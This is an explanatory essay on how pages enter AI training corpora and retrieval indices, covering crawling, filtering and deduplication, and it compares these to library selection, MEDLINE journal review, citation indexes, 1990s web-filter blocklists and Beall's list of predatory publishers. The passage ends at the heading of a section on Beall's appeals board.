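# Who decides what enters AI training corpora and retrieval indices, and how

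## How a page reaches a training corpus or a retrieval index

A language model learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text, its training corpus, which the developer assembles before releasing the model. Many AI products also look things up while the user waits, by searching a retrieval index, a store of documents that a program can query almost instantly. An answer engine, such as ChatGPT's search feature or Google's AI Mode, is an AI system that searches such an index and writes an answer with citations. The training corpus can differ a good deal from the documents a model looks up, so Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, treat training and retrieval as separate pipelines.

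The pipelines for training corpora and retrieval indices both start with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to find more. Crawlers collect far more than developers want to keep, so developers narrow the collection with source lists and quality filters. A source list names sites, publishers or journals to admit (an allowlist) or exclude (a blocklist). A quality filter is a rule or a trained classifier (a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort things) that scores each document and drops those below a threshold. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides every such method into a utility function, which turns a document into a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses that number to decide whether to drop, keep or repeat the document. Lists and filters also remove material that nobody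 meant to exclude, which is usually called overblocking.

Suppose a two-doctor clinic in Essex, England, publishes a page of advice on mastitis, a painful inflammation of the breast common in nursing mothers. The page has a few hundred words of English, a summary in Polish for local patients and a table of antibiotic doses. It is accurate, but hardly any other sites link to it.

### The route into a training corpus

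The web has no central registry of pages, according to Google's guide to how its search works. A crawler therefore has to find the clinic's site through a link or a sitemap, which is a list of pages that the site owner supplies. A well-behaved crawler then checks robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. The site owner decides what the file allows, perhaps unknowingly if a web designer pasted in a ready-made version that turns AI crawlers away. *RFC 9309*, the IETF's technical standard for robots.txt, says crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization".

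The crawl operator then decides which pages to fetch. Many training corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose crawler obeys robots.txt and fetches about three billion pages in each crawl. That is a small part of the web, so the operator ranks sites by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site lies to the rest of the web. Each other site adds 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path from it, so a site that links directly to the clinic adds 1 to the clinic's score and a site two links away adds 1/2. In *Mixture of questions* (Hugo and Nagel, 2023), a thread on Common Crawl's user forum, the engineer Sebastian Nagel says that a domain's rank determines how many of its addresses the crawl samples. The crawl therefore includes many pages from a hospital chain but perhaps only the clinic's home page. In an earlier thread, *Questions about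 using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (Tristan and Nagel, 2022), Nagel described a random factor in the choice of new addresses and a rule that removes any address unseen for 13 months.

From this point, dataset builders handle the page, and they may or may not work for the laboratory that trains the model. Two teams have published figures for the whole process. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers the data that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, prepared for its own model. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers an English corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan. Both teams began with Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024.

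| *Olmo 3*: after this step | Documents left (billions) | Li and colleagues: after this step | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 | Text extraction | 184.9 |
| Rules on address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.7 | Removal of exact copies | 41.4 |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 | Address blocklist | 39.1 |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 | Rules on the text | 34.2 |
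| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 | Quality scores | 23.2 |
| Final mix | 3.15 | Removal of near-copies and paraphrases | 6.4 |

About one in eighty documents in the first *Olmo 3* row remains in the last, but this ratio understates the clinic's chances because crawlers fetch the same pages repeatedly and each visit counts as a document. Exact copies alone made up more than three quarters of Li and colleagues' collection. After removing copies, the Allen Institute's team had 9.7 billion documents left and put roughly a third of them into the final mix.

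A filter can exclude a clinic's page because of its web address. The *Olmo 3* team removed about 2.3 billion documents whose addresses contained banned words or parts of words, using lists that the builders of two earlier corpora had compiled. Banning the string "sex" to keep out pornography also excludes a clinic with "essex" in its domain name. Some builders also apply a word list to the text, which can exclude a page on mastitis because it names parts of the body. Albalak and colleagues relay a warning that such lists remove legal and medical pages.

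The next filters use simple counts. Length limits removed 103.4 billion documents from the *Olmo 3* pool, more than any other rule. The dose table could also get the page rejected, because a widely copied rule excludes text in which fewer than 80 per cent of the characters are letters. Li and colleagues lowered that figure to 26 per cent after finding that it excluded science pages full of formulas. Language detection also depends on the chosen threshold. A classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the Polish summary lowers that estimate. At 0.6, the page passes at Meituan, where the threshold was 0.5, but fails at the Allen Institute, where it was 0.65.

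Quality filters are harder to predict because, according to Albalak and colleagues, "high-quality" has no settled meaning for training text. They cite an experiment in which a filter trained on Wikipedia, books and news favoured school newspapers from wealthier, more educated and urban areas. At Meituan, Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 500,000 documents and trained a much smaller model to imitate its scores. They excluded any page that scored too low on even one of four criteria: writing, coherence, completeness and safety. An outside supplier or contractor can therefore shape a corpus without choosing individual pages. In this case, Meituan's engineers set the thresholds, but the scores were modelled on GPT-4o's.

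If a clinic's page took most of its advice from a national leaflet, deduplication may remove it. The *Olmo 3* team compared pages by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of short word sequences two pages share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. It aimed to catch pairs scoring about 0.8 or higher, and kept the most recently crawled page from each group of near-copies. The advice therefore survives, though perhaps not in the clinic's version. Matching pages by meaning is riskier. Li and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 37.5 per cent, even among the most similar pairs, when one match was enough to remove a page. Requiring several matches lowered the rate only to 28 per cent.

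The laboratory makes the last decision when it sets the mixing weights, the share of training that each kind of text receives. For *Olmo 3*, researchers trained many tiny models on different blends of 24 topics and other sources, then chose the blend that they predicted would do best on a set of benchmark tasks. Science and software gained share. Health pages therefore compete with programming tutorials on how much they help with test questions. Within each topic the team ranked pages by a quality score x, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and set the number of repetitions by a curve:

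f(x) = 0 for x < 0.40, and f(x) = C(x − 0.40)^p · e^(λ(x − 0.40)) for x ≥ 0.40.

They chose C, p and λ for each topic so that the area under the curve yielded the planned amount of text and the best pages appeared no more than seven times on average. A mastitis page in the bottom 40 per cent of health pages is removed, while one near the top can be repeated several times. Other laboratories choose differently. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes deliberately keeping some middling and poor material to preserve variety, so a page discarded for one model could be useful for another.

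### The route into an answer

Live search also begins with robots.txt, where a site can set different rules for search and training crawlers. It can admit OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, while refusing its training crawler, GPTBot, or the reverse. If a site refuses OAI-SearchBot, its pages no longer appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though they can still appear as navigational links. A third agent, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages in response to users' requests, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to it. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that on 9 December 2025 the company removed wording that said this agent followed robots.txt.

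After crawling, the search provider decides which pages to index. Google groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative one to show, so a clinic that copied a leaflet can lose out here too. Poor content can also keep a page out of the index, and Google doesn't guarantee that it will crawl, index or show a page, even if the site follows all its guidelines. The clinic has a better chance in ranking, where Google weighs hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location. A mother searching from Essex may well see a local page that would not have been favoured in any training mix.

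Answer engines add another selection step. A page must be in Google's index and eligible for a snippet, the short extract under a search result, before Google will show it in an AI feature. Solis's *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique* quotes Google's explanation that AI Mode then uses "query fan-out", breaking a question into subtopics and running many searches at once. The clinic might be found under "antibiotics while breastfeeding" and missed under "mastitis". Outsiders disagree about which store those searches reach. PPC Land's *AI Mode* describes experiments by the agency DEJAN suggesting that Google uses a faster, lower-quality layer called FastSearch instead of its full ranked search, though Google has not confirmed this. The clinic's owner can therefore learn whether Google has indexed the page without knowing whether AI Mode ever considers it. AI Mode may also retrieve a page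 but not cite it, or not use it at all.

States can intervene at any point along both routes, by banning a source or by giving excluded parties a right to complain. Sometimes they influence what enters a corpus while doing something else. Klonick and DiResta describe an August 2026 auction in a New York bankruptcy court, in which Google bid $10 million for the internal records of the defunct Spirit Airlines, partly to improve its AI models. The court's job was to recover money for creditors, and no one in the proceeding was responsible for considering how the records would affect a training corpus.

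### Why exclusion lasts longer in a model

If a clinic is missing from ChatGPT's answers because its robots.txt file blocks OAI-SearchBot, the owner can delete the blocking line, and OpenAI's search systems adjust in about 24 hours. Google promises no such timetable for a page it left out of its index for poor quality, but the owner can rewrite the page and wait for the crawler to return.

A finished model has no equivalent. The web pages used to train *Olmo 3* go up to 31 December 2024 and its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, while the report on the model appeared in December 2025. If the clinic corrected an antibiotic dose in January 2025, the correction came too late, and whatever the model learned from the old page stayed in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To fix that, the laboratory would have to collect the page again, get it through the filters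 and retrain, which no laboratory will do for one clinic. At the speed the team reports, the main training run of the larger model would take about a month on 1,024 graphics processors.

Retrieval makes up for some of this, since an answer engine that finds the corrected page can use it in place of what the model learned in training. The page's owner can also run a search to see whether the page appears, whereas it is very hard for an outsider to establish what a model learned from it. However, a source can disappear from answers as quickly as it can return, as Reddit nearly did from ChatGPT's citations within a week in August 2026.

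### Four questions, and the comparison with libraries

The clinic's troubles raise four questions that apply to any system of selection. The first is transparency, or whether outsiders can read the rules and lists and work out why a page is in or out. The second is appeal, or whether an excluded party can have someone review the decision and reverse it. The third is bias, or which groups the lists and filters exclude more often than others, such as small publishers, speakers of certain languages or writers on certain subjects. The fourth is gaming, or how easily someone who knows the rules can get bad material in or push a rival out.

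Librarians and the editors of journal indexes faced all four long before anyone trained a language model. They also use written criteria and lists to choose for readers from more material than they can hold, and their readers seldom notice what is left out. Klonick and DiResta count libraries, newspapers and encyclopedias among the earlier gatekeepers. They argue that none was neutral, but that a reader could see the source and, at least in principle, identify the institution that had made the choice.

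The comparison weakens with scale. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes the breadth of web data as "infeasible to curate or enumerate manually". A librarian who judged one page a second, day and night, would need about 8,000 years for the 252.6 billion documents that went into *Olmo 3*. The team's filtering programs made a first pass over them for about $11,300, or less than five cents per million documents.

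Automation also makes mistakes larger, because a badly set threshold removes every page of the same kind, whereas a librarian who misjudges a pamphlet loses only that pamphlet. Li and colleagues calculated that the conventional text rules would have kept 12.7 billion of their 39.1 billion documents. By dropping five rules, loosening three and exempting mathematics, science and code, they kept 34.2 billion, about 21.5 billion more.

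Nobody in particular rejected the page, which is the hardest difference for anyone who wants to complain. The *Olmo 3* team took its address lists from two other projects, most of its text rules from a third and its sentence rules from a fourth. Each group published its part, and none of them considered the clinic. Common Crawl comes closest to having a named selector. A contributor to another thread on its forum, *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl*, credits Nagel personally with the choices that determine which pages the crawl favours, and wishes someone would measure those choices independently.

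## How libraries and indexes chose and blocked material, 1930s to 2003

Readers in the United States can usually find a written rule for how their public library chooses books, and someone who answers for it. Librarians wrote those rules partly to protect books from people who wanted them removed. The editors of scientific indexes, who had to keep their lists short, told outsiders less about how they chose. The companies that sold web filters to libraries in the 1990s kept their lists of blocked sites secret.

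### Public libraries and the challenged book

The American Library Association (ALA), the professional body of US librarians, approved its first Library Bill of Rights on 19 June 1939. According to the ALA's *First Library Bill of Rights?*, its council modelled the text on a statement by Forrest Spaulding, a librarian in Des Moines, Iowa, and the original covered unbiased book selection, balanced collections and open meeting rooms. Under the current wording, in the ALA's *Library Bill of Rights* (1939), libraries should also not exclude material because of the "origin, background, or views" of its creators. The ALA's manual linked the document to the banning of John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. *Reexamining the Origins of the Adoption* (2014) disputes this link, and the dates support the correction, since the ALA announced its committee on those bans in December 1939, six months after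 adopting the text.

A librarian can't use principles like these to choose between two novels, so each library needs its own selection policy. The American Library Association's *Selection & Reconsideration Policy Toolkit for Public, School, & Academic Libraries* lists what such a policy should cover, including responsibility for selection, the criteria, controversial material, gifts, and "weeding" (the routine removal of worn or outdated items). The association's *Sample Reconsideration or Statement of Concern Form* adds that the library's governing board should approve the policy and that everyone with an interest should be able to read it.

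A resident who wants a book removed can ask for reconsideration. Under the New Jersey State Library's *Model Request for Removal/Reconsideration of Library Material Form and Procedures* (2025), the person first talks to a librarian or senior staff member, then takes the complaint informally to the library director. If that fails, the person fills in a form listing the concerns and the reasons to reconsider the book. Under the American Library Association (ALA)'s *Formal Reconsideration*, the library should acknowledge the form promptly and send the complainant the steps and a timeline. A committee then examines the book and makes a recommendation. The model report in the ALA's *Guidelines for Reconsideration Committees* includes the members' reasons for their view, the majority and minority positions, and the members' signatures.

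New Jersey's model lets residents borrow a challenged book until the committee makes its final decision. The American Library Association's *Statement of Policy* says no single staff member or administrator should be able to remove anything. It also lets both sides appeal to the library's board.

These procedures protect only books the library already owns. If no librarian orders a book, its author has no such form to fill in. A reader can suggest a purchase, but gets no comparable hearing if the library declines. A librarian who wants to avoid a fight can therefore choose not to buy the book. Historians have found far better records of librarians who resisted pressure than of those who quietly gave in.

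### Asheim on selection and censorship

In *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953), the library scholar Lester Asheim asked whether a librarian who declines to buy a book is any different from a censor. He imagined a reader who can't borrow James Joyce's *Ulysses* because customs officers stopped it at the border, a local pressure group forced it off the shelves, or the librarian decided not to buy it. The result for the reader is the same in each case, but librarians call only their own decision "selection".

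Asheim tests several defences and finds most of them weak. One is that a librarian controls a single building while a censor controls a whole town or country. He replies that in many towns the library is the only real source of books, so its refusal works as a local ban. Lack of money and space is a better excuse, since no library can hold everything, but he admits that librarians would turn down some books even with unlimited funds. Professional standards do not settle the matter either, because librarians and censors both appeal to an author's sincerity, the quality of the writing, the likely effect on readers and the customs of the community. Under any of these standards, a reader can mistake dislike of a book's ideas for a judgement of its merit.

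Asheim answers that selectors look for reasons to keep a book, while censors look for reasons to reject it. A selector weighs the whole work and lets its strengths outweigh small faults. A censor can condemn 500 pages for one word, or ignore the text and ask about the author's politics, race or religion. Asheim says librarians also censor when, out of "devotion to three square meals a day", they avoid a book because it might bring complaints.

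Asheim acknowledges the objection that this distinguishes only motives and leaves the outcome for the reader unchanged. He answers that a man whose surgeon amputates his leg to save his life is in a different position from a man whose surgeon does it out of sadism, even though both lose a leg. The analogy is weak on an important point, because a patient knows that his leg is gone and can ask the surgeon why, whereas a reader may never learn that the library considered *Ulysses* at all. Asheim also concedes that people misdescribe their motives, so outsiders have to check what they say against what they do.

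Asheim's distinction is more useful as a check on conduct. An outsider can often find out whether a decision was based on the whole work or a fragment, and on the content or the author, without knowing the motive. The check also works on a program, which has no motives. By his standard, the banned strings in *Olmo 3*'s address filter resemble censorship in method, even if the engineers only wanted a better model. Pinnell-Stevens, in *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*, applied the distinction to the internet half a century later and still considered it definitive.

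Looking for reasons to keep a book helps less when there are more good candidates than places. Someone then has to rank the candidates, and ranking was the main problem for the people who built scientific indexes.

### MEDLINE and its committee

Doctors and medical researchers look for papers in PubMed, a free database run by the US National Library of Medicine (NLM). Its core is MEDLINE, for which the NLM chooses journals one at a time. The committee that advised on these choices dates from 1987, according to the NLM's *About the Literature Selection Technical Review Committee (LSTRC)*. Its fifteen members included scientists, physicians and medical librarians.

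According to a 2004 fact sheet from the National Library of Medicine, the committee met three times a year and examined about 140 journals each time, so it could not have a specialist for every field. Each journal received a score from 0 to 5 and needed at least 4.0. About 4,700 of the world's estimated 13,000 to 14,000 biomedical journals were in the database. The committee considered how many good journals a field already had, so a sound journal in a crowded field could be rejected. Editors could write in support of their journal, but the library told them not to contact committee members and discouraged large numbers of letters that merely expressed support.

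The National Library of Medicine (NLM) publishes its criteria for choosing journals. *Journal Selection for MEDLINE* groups them under scope and coverage, editorial policies, rigour, production, and impact. Reviewers may ask whether another scientist could repeat the experiments from the description, whether authors disclose conflicts of interest, or whether the journal covers a neglected region or subject. But the NLM judges each journal as a whole and uses no fixed list of criteria. This makes it harder for a bad publisher to get in by meeting a checklist, and for a good one to prove that the NLM broke its own rules.

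Outsiders could not watch the committee's discussions. In a notice for the February 2025 meeting, the National Library of Medicine (NLM) said that early disclosure of the titles under review, or of who was present from the journals, could "significantly frustrate" the evaluation. The 2024 version of the NLM's *Journal Selection for MEDLINE* gave the final decision to the library's director rather than the committee.

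The US government ended the committee in 2025, and outside consultants now review each journal.

| | 2004 | Latest rules and figures |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | Standing committee of fifteen | At least two consultants per journal, usually a scientist and a medical librarian |
| Share of reviewed journals accepted | 25–30% | 14% in fiscal 2024, 8% in fiscal 2025 |
| Wait after a first rejection | Two or four years, depending on the score | Two years |
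| Wait after a later rejection | Four years | Three years |

The NLM Technical Bulletin's *Modernizing Journal Selection at the National Library of Medicine* (2025) gave greater transparency and efficiency as the aims of the review behind the change. But the public now knows less about who makes the final decision. In the blog post *MEDLINE: From Committee to Consultants* (2025), the medical librarian eagledawg compared the selection page before and after the change and found that it no longer named the director as the final decision-maker and said only that the NLM decides.

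A critic quoted in *Open access (15) PubMed and PubMed Central (5)*, a message on a health-information forum, argues that using two consultants instead of a committee makes the choice of journals much easier to politicise, because a director can ignore the consultants without first having to replace a committee of unpredictable members. The same critic notes that the NLM had used consultants for years to choose journals for PubMed Central, its free archive of full articles. A director could also overrule the old committee, but it was a standing group whose members could notice a pattern across hundreds of decisions and object to it.

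There is little sign so far that the change has altered the database. *Information retrieval in uncertain times* (2025), from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, reports minimal noticeable effects on literature searches. Fewer journals are being accepted, but the acceptance rate was already low, at 11 to 17 per cent from 2012 to 2024, according to the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE Journal Selection Statistics*. In fiscal 2025 the NLM evaluated only 145 journals while it revised the process, and 11 passed, compared with about 19 at the average rate of the previous thirteen years. The federal shutdown in October 2025 then halted additions, according to BMJ Group's *PubMed is running on autopilot during shutdown*, so the next year's total will also be hard to interpret.

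Under the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE Policies*, the publisher of a rejected journal has 60 days to appeal by pointing to a factual error in the review report that could have substantially changed the result. Disagreement about the science isn't grounds for appeal. If NLM staff accept the appeal, the NLM evaluates the original application again without new material. If the journal is rejected a second time, the waiting period restarts from the date of that rejection.

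Journals already in MEDLINE have less protection than a challenged library book. If the NLM has concerns about a journal's quality, it tells the publisher what they are and immediately stops processing new articles. The publisher then has 90 days to apply for re-evaluation, which typically takes seven to ten months. If the journal passes, the NLM indexes the articles that appeared in the meantime. If it fails, they stay out and the decision is final. The NLM has reason to stop first, because doctors may act on a bad paper during the review, but a journal that did nothing wrong can still have its new articles missing from searches for most of a year.

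Entry requirements also favour large publishers. The National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE Application and Evaluation Process* requires at least 12 months of publication, 40 peer-reviewed articles and an electronic edition. Journals in any language may apply, but their peer-reviewed articles need English titles and abstracts. A large publishing house meets these conditions routinely, while a small medical society in a poor country may have to raise money for a translator.

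### Bradford's law and the Science Citation Index

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI) in Philadelphia, had a statistical argument for keeping an index small. His Science Citation Index recorded which papers cited which, so that a researcher could find newer work that drew on an older paper. The index began with about 600 journals. Garfield recalled starting an earlier product, Current Contents, with 150 (*In Truth, The 'Flood' Of Scientific Literature Is Only A Myth*, 1991).

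The argument rests on a pattern that the British librarian Samuel Bradford described in 1934. When journals are ranked by how many articles they carry on a subject, then divided into groups that each supply the same number of those articles, the number of journals in successive groups grows roughly as 1 : n : n², where n depends on the subject. For example, if 300 articles on cholera appear in a year and n is 4, three groups would supply 100 articles each, but the second group would contain about 4 times as many journals as the first, and the third about 16 times as many.

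| Group | Journals | Articles on cholera | Articles per journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| Middle | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Outer | 80 | 100 | 1.25 |

An indexer who covers 25 journals finds two thirds of the articles. Finding the rest requires 80 more journals, most of which carry only one relevant paper. Finding a further 100 articles would require another 320 journals.

Bradford's law concerned single subjects, but Garfield found the same concentration in science as a whole. In The Scientist (1996), he reported that 100 of the 3,400 journals in the 1994 index accounted for 22 per cent of its articles and 44 per cent of the articles cited. About 500 accounted for half the articles and more than 70 per cent of what scientists cited. He concluded that it was "irrelevant how many journals are really out there".

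These figures come from journals that ISI had already chosen. ISI didn't count citations in journals outside its index, so a Mexican journal that Mexican doctors cited constantly in other Mexican journals would look unimportant. The concentration is probably real anyway, because small local journals publish few papers. But the figures can't show which of the thousands of journals outside the core deserved a place in the index.

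In *Lost Science in the Third World*, an article in *Scientific American*, the journalist Gibbs (1995) reported that ISI's index covered about 3,300 of the world's 70,000 scientific journals, and that the number from developing countries had fallen from 80 in 1981 to 50 in 1993. Luis Benítez-Bribiesca edited a Mexican medical journal that ISI had admitted in the 1970s and dropped after an economic crisis in 1982 delayed publication by six months. The journal then switched to English, changed its name to *Archives of Medical Research*, hired an American editor and recruited an international board. ISI still refused it, Benítez-Bribiesca said, because other scientists did not cite the board members enough. Gibbs quotes him as saying that nobody cites the journal because nobody knows it, and nobody knows it because the international indexes leave it out.

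Garfield (1997), in *A Statistically Valid Definition of Bias Is Needed*, reprinted a clarification that *Scientific American* published in October 1995. An earlier article in the magazine had said that a journal must buy a $10,000 subscription to qualify for indexing. ISI said it had never required any purchase, and the magazine added that it had not meant to present citation counts as the only criterion. Garfield also argued that ISI had not shut out scientists from poorer countries, because they increasingly published in international journals. The index contained 904 articles by Mexican authors in 1981 and 2,478 in 1994. He also doubted that indexing causes citation. For example, the Indian scientist Shambu Nath De published classic work on cholera in a well-known British journal in the 1950s but did not receive full recognition in his lifetime.

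The figures for Mexican authors show that Mexican scientists could reach the index through foreign journals, but Benítez-Bribiesca had made a different complaint. The editors of those journals decide which Mexican problems are interesting. He told Gibbs that they had turned down Mexican work on new microbes connected with cholera, and predicted that they would find the work important if cholera reached Texas.

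It is harder to settle whether exclusion caused the neglect or merely reflected weak journals. Rogério Meneghini of the University of São Paulo followed papers by 487 Brazilian biochemists over 15 years. Gibbs reports that their articles averaged more than seven citations in international journals and 1.9 in Brazilian journals, only three of which were in the index. Exclusion could explain this gap, but so could a habit of sending the best work abroad. Benítez-Bribiesca admitted that even the doctors on his board sent 70 per cent of their papers to European or American journals. Meneghini thought that Brazil's 400 scientific journals had weak editorial policies or none.

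Money limited what ISI could do. Garfield told Gibbs that a meeting a decade earlier had proposed raising $250,000 to add 300 journals from developing countries, or about $830 a journal. No foundation or agency would pay. In his 1997 reply, he also said that nobody had an objective definition of bias in an index, because one would have to index every journal first to learn which deserved priority. He suggested that scientists in each region evaluate their own journals and send ISI a ranked list. Brazil had already done much of that work. According to Gibbs, a review there picked out 20 excellent journals, and the index covered two of them. Most of the excluded journals may well have been poor, but the index still missed most of the good ones. Relying on citations had another weakness because editors can inflate them, and citation indexes later delisted some journals for this reason.

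### Changing a subject heading

A library can also make a book hard to find by describing it badly. Many libraries use the subject headings of the Library of Congress, which accepts proposals for new or changed terms, mostly from cataloguers at other libraries. The proposer supplies evidence that published works use the term, the Library posts a tentative list for comment, and its specialists decide and publish a summary of their reasons. In 2014 students and librarians at Dartmouth College asked the Library to replace "Illegal aliens" with "Undocumented immigrants". It refused, partly because the existing heading was a legal term. In 2016, after the ALA had backed the change, the Library announced that it would drop the heading, but Republicans in the House of Representatives used its funding bill to press it to keep the wording of federal law. The Library finally adopted "Noncitizens" and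 "Illegal immigration" in November 2021, seven years after the original request. Anyone could follow the dispute in public documents.

### Web filters and the secret blocklists

Librarians choose which books to order, but an internet connection brings in the whole web unless someone blocks part of it. In the 1990s, companies such as N2H2, Websense and SurfControl began selling filters with blocklists of web addresses, sorted into categories such as pornography or gambling. A library chose which categories to block, but the company decided which sites belonged in them. The companies treated their lists as trade secrets, so a librarian could test individual addresses but not read the list. Dataset builders later reused web-filter lists to clean AI training corpora.

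In *Mainstream Loudoun v. Board of Trustees* (1998), federal judge Leonie Brinkema struck down a Virginia public library's internet filtering policy. The Loudoun County library had put a filter called X-Stop on all its computers, and adults who wanted a page unblocked had to apply in writing with their name and a reason. Brinkema found that the board did not know the vendor's criteria for blocking pages, and ruled that a public library could not escape its constitutional duties by handing the decision to a private company.

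Congress nevertheless passed the Children's Internet Protection Act in 2000, which requires libraries that accept certain federal discounts or grants for internet access to use filters. The filters must block images that are obscene or show child sexual abuse and, when a minor is using the computer, images that are "harmful to minors". Staff may switch the filter off for "bona fide research or other lawful purpose", but only for adults if the library receives the discounts. The law covers images, but commercial filters of the time often blocked whole sites, including their text.

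The ALA and others sued, and in May 2002 a three-judge court in Philadelphia struck down the library provisions in *American Library Association v. United States*. The researcher Ben Edelman had run a very large set of web addresses through four leading filters and collected more than 6,700 that he considered wrongly blocked. The court's examples of overblocking include a Christian orphanage in Honduras and a Nevada branch of the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic men's organisation. Edelman's collection shows that mistakes were numerous but gives no error rate. The government's own expert examined what filters had blocked in libraries and found that between about 6 and 15 per cent of the blocked pages did not meet even the vendors' definitions of sexual content, which are broader than the legal ones. The filters also let a good deal of pornography through.

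*See No Evil* (2002), a study by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health-policy organisation, measured the share of harmless pages that filters blocked, whereas the court's figure is the share of blocked pages that were harmless. The foundation's researchers searched for 24 health topics and tested seven filters on the results, about 3,000 health sites and 500 pornographic ones. Moving from the least to the most restrictive settings raised the share of health sites blocked from 1.4 to 24 per cent, but raised the share of pornographic sites blocked only from 87 to 91 per cent.

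Whoever configured the filter thus mattered at least as much as the company that wrote the list. Even with careful settings, filters blocked about one in ten of the health sites found by searching for sexual terms such as "condoms" or "gay". A teenager with a question about safe sex was therefore more likely to find a page blocked than one with a question about diabetes, and would be less willing to discuss the question with a librarian.

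In June 2003 the Supreme Court reversed the Philadelphia ruling by six votes to three in *United States v. American Library Association*. The justices disagreed over a question close to Asheim's. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, compared filtering to a library's ordinary decision not to collect pornography. Justice David Souter, dissenting, thought it was more like buying an encyclopedia and cutting out pages. Souter's comparison fits the economics better, because a library saves money and shelf space by not buying a book but must take an extra step to block a page its internet connection already provides.

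Rehnquist saw little problem with overblocking because an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a site or switch off the filter. The government's lawyer had told the Court that the patron would not need to give a reason. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote helped form the majority, relied on that assurance. He left room for a new lawsuit if a library could not unblock pages or made it too hard for adults to reach lawful ones.

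Unblocking on request is a kind of appeal, and it can take minutes for an adult who knows which page is missing, far less than a MEDLINE review. But Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent that patrons are unlikely to know what a filter blocks, and so whether it is worth asking a librarian to turn it off. The trial court had also found that many were too embarrassed to ask. Unblocking also does little for the owner of a blocked site. If a librarian turns the filter off for one reader, the site stays on the vendor's list, and every other library with the same settings continues to block it.

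Someone outside the company would have had to read the list itself to correct it. The companies encrypted their lists, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, even for research. The Act also allows the Librarian of Congress to grant exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In October 2000 the Librarian exempted lists of websites that filters block. A researcher could now decrypt a list and count its mistakes without breaking that rule, but the exemption did not permit anyone to distribute a decryption program, and the software's licence terms still applied. Edelman asked a court to confirm that he could decrypt and publish N2H2's list, but a judge dismissed the case in 2003 without ruling on the question.

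The Librarian renewed the exemption that October, after the programmer Seth Finkelstein testified about his work decrypting blocklists. The renewed exemption did not cover lists that only protect against spam or malicious software. In 2006 supporters relied on the evidence from 2003 instead of presenting anything new, and the Librarian let the exemption lapse.

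## Beall's list of predatory journals, 2008 to 2017

Open-access journals are free to read, and many charge authors a fee for each paper they accept, so they earn more by rejecting fewer papers. In the late 2000s, a growing number of publishers took the fees but faked or skipped peer review, in which other specialists check a paper before it appears. Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, called such publishers "predatory" and kept a public blocklist of them until January 2017. Many universities came to treat the list as official, so a scientist could lose credit for a paper because Beall had judged its publisher predatory.

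### How the list grew

Beall recalls in *What I learned from predatory publishers* that in 2008 and 2009 he began receiving junk emails inviting him to write for new library journals he had never heard of. He printed them out and then posted a short list of the publishers online. For a time he also kept a "Watchlist" of borderline cases, but readers treated it the same as the main list.

In January 2012 Beall launched a blog, *Scholarly Open Access*. He listed 59 predatory publishers that March and 181 by October, according to Science's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* By 2015 he was listing 693 publishers and 507 stand-alone journals. He did this largely in his own time, often getting up at four in the morning.

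Beall says that many universities refused academic credit for papers in journals on his lists. The library of UTM, a Malaysian university, linked to the lists on its *Research Support* page, alongside a list of publishers that "do not count" with the country's higher-education ministry. Yeates reports in *After Beall's 'List of predatory publishers'* that Australia's business deans' council removed a number of journals from its quality list in 2016 solely because Beall had listed them. In *Caution with the continued use of Jeffrey Beall's "predatory" open access publishing lists*, Teixeira da Silva (2017) objects that the *Journal of Threatened Taxa* used the lists to restrict which papers its authors could cite.

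### Public criteria and private grounds

The third edition of Beall's rules, *Criteria for Determining Predatory Open-Access Publishers* (Beall, 2015), contains 28 warning signs. Some describe plain deceit, such as inventing editorial board members or sending authors a surprise invoice. Others are minor or ambiguous, such as boastful language, locked PDFs or a contact page with only a web form. Beall added 26 signs of poor standards that "do not equal predatory criteria", including cluttered advertising and free email addresses.

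Oddly, he put evidence that a publisher "does not really conduct a bona fide peer review" in the second group. Yeates thinks this criterion matters more than all the others together. He also points out that respectable journals, such as the student-run *Harvard Educational Review*, which Beall never listed, could fail some of the others. The document doesn't specify how many signs a listing required, and Teixeira da Silva, a long-standing critic, says Beall never answered when people asked whether one was enough. In *Format Aside*, Olivarez, Bales and colleagues had three people independently apply the criteria to library journals and concluded that the criteria were subjective.

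Beall wrote blog posts about some publishers, but the list itself gave no reasons for any entry. He relied on what he called "back-channel" feedback from authors. Many tips came from academics who had received a bill after a journal accepted their paper, according to infoDOCKET's *Scholarly Publishing* (2013). Others forwarded unsolicited invitations to write, review or join a board. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Why Beall's blacklist of predatory journals died*, Beall said he kept his reasons for particular listings confidential because his informants often feared retaliation. Fear of retaliation is a good reason to withhold an informant's name, but not to withhold evidence that anyone could see on a publisher's website, such as plagiarised articles or a false address.

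### The appeals board

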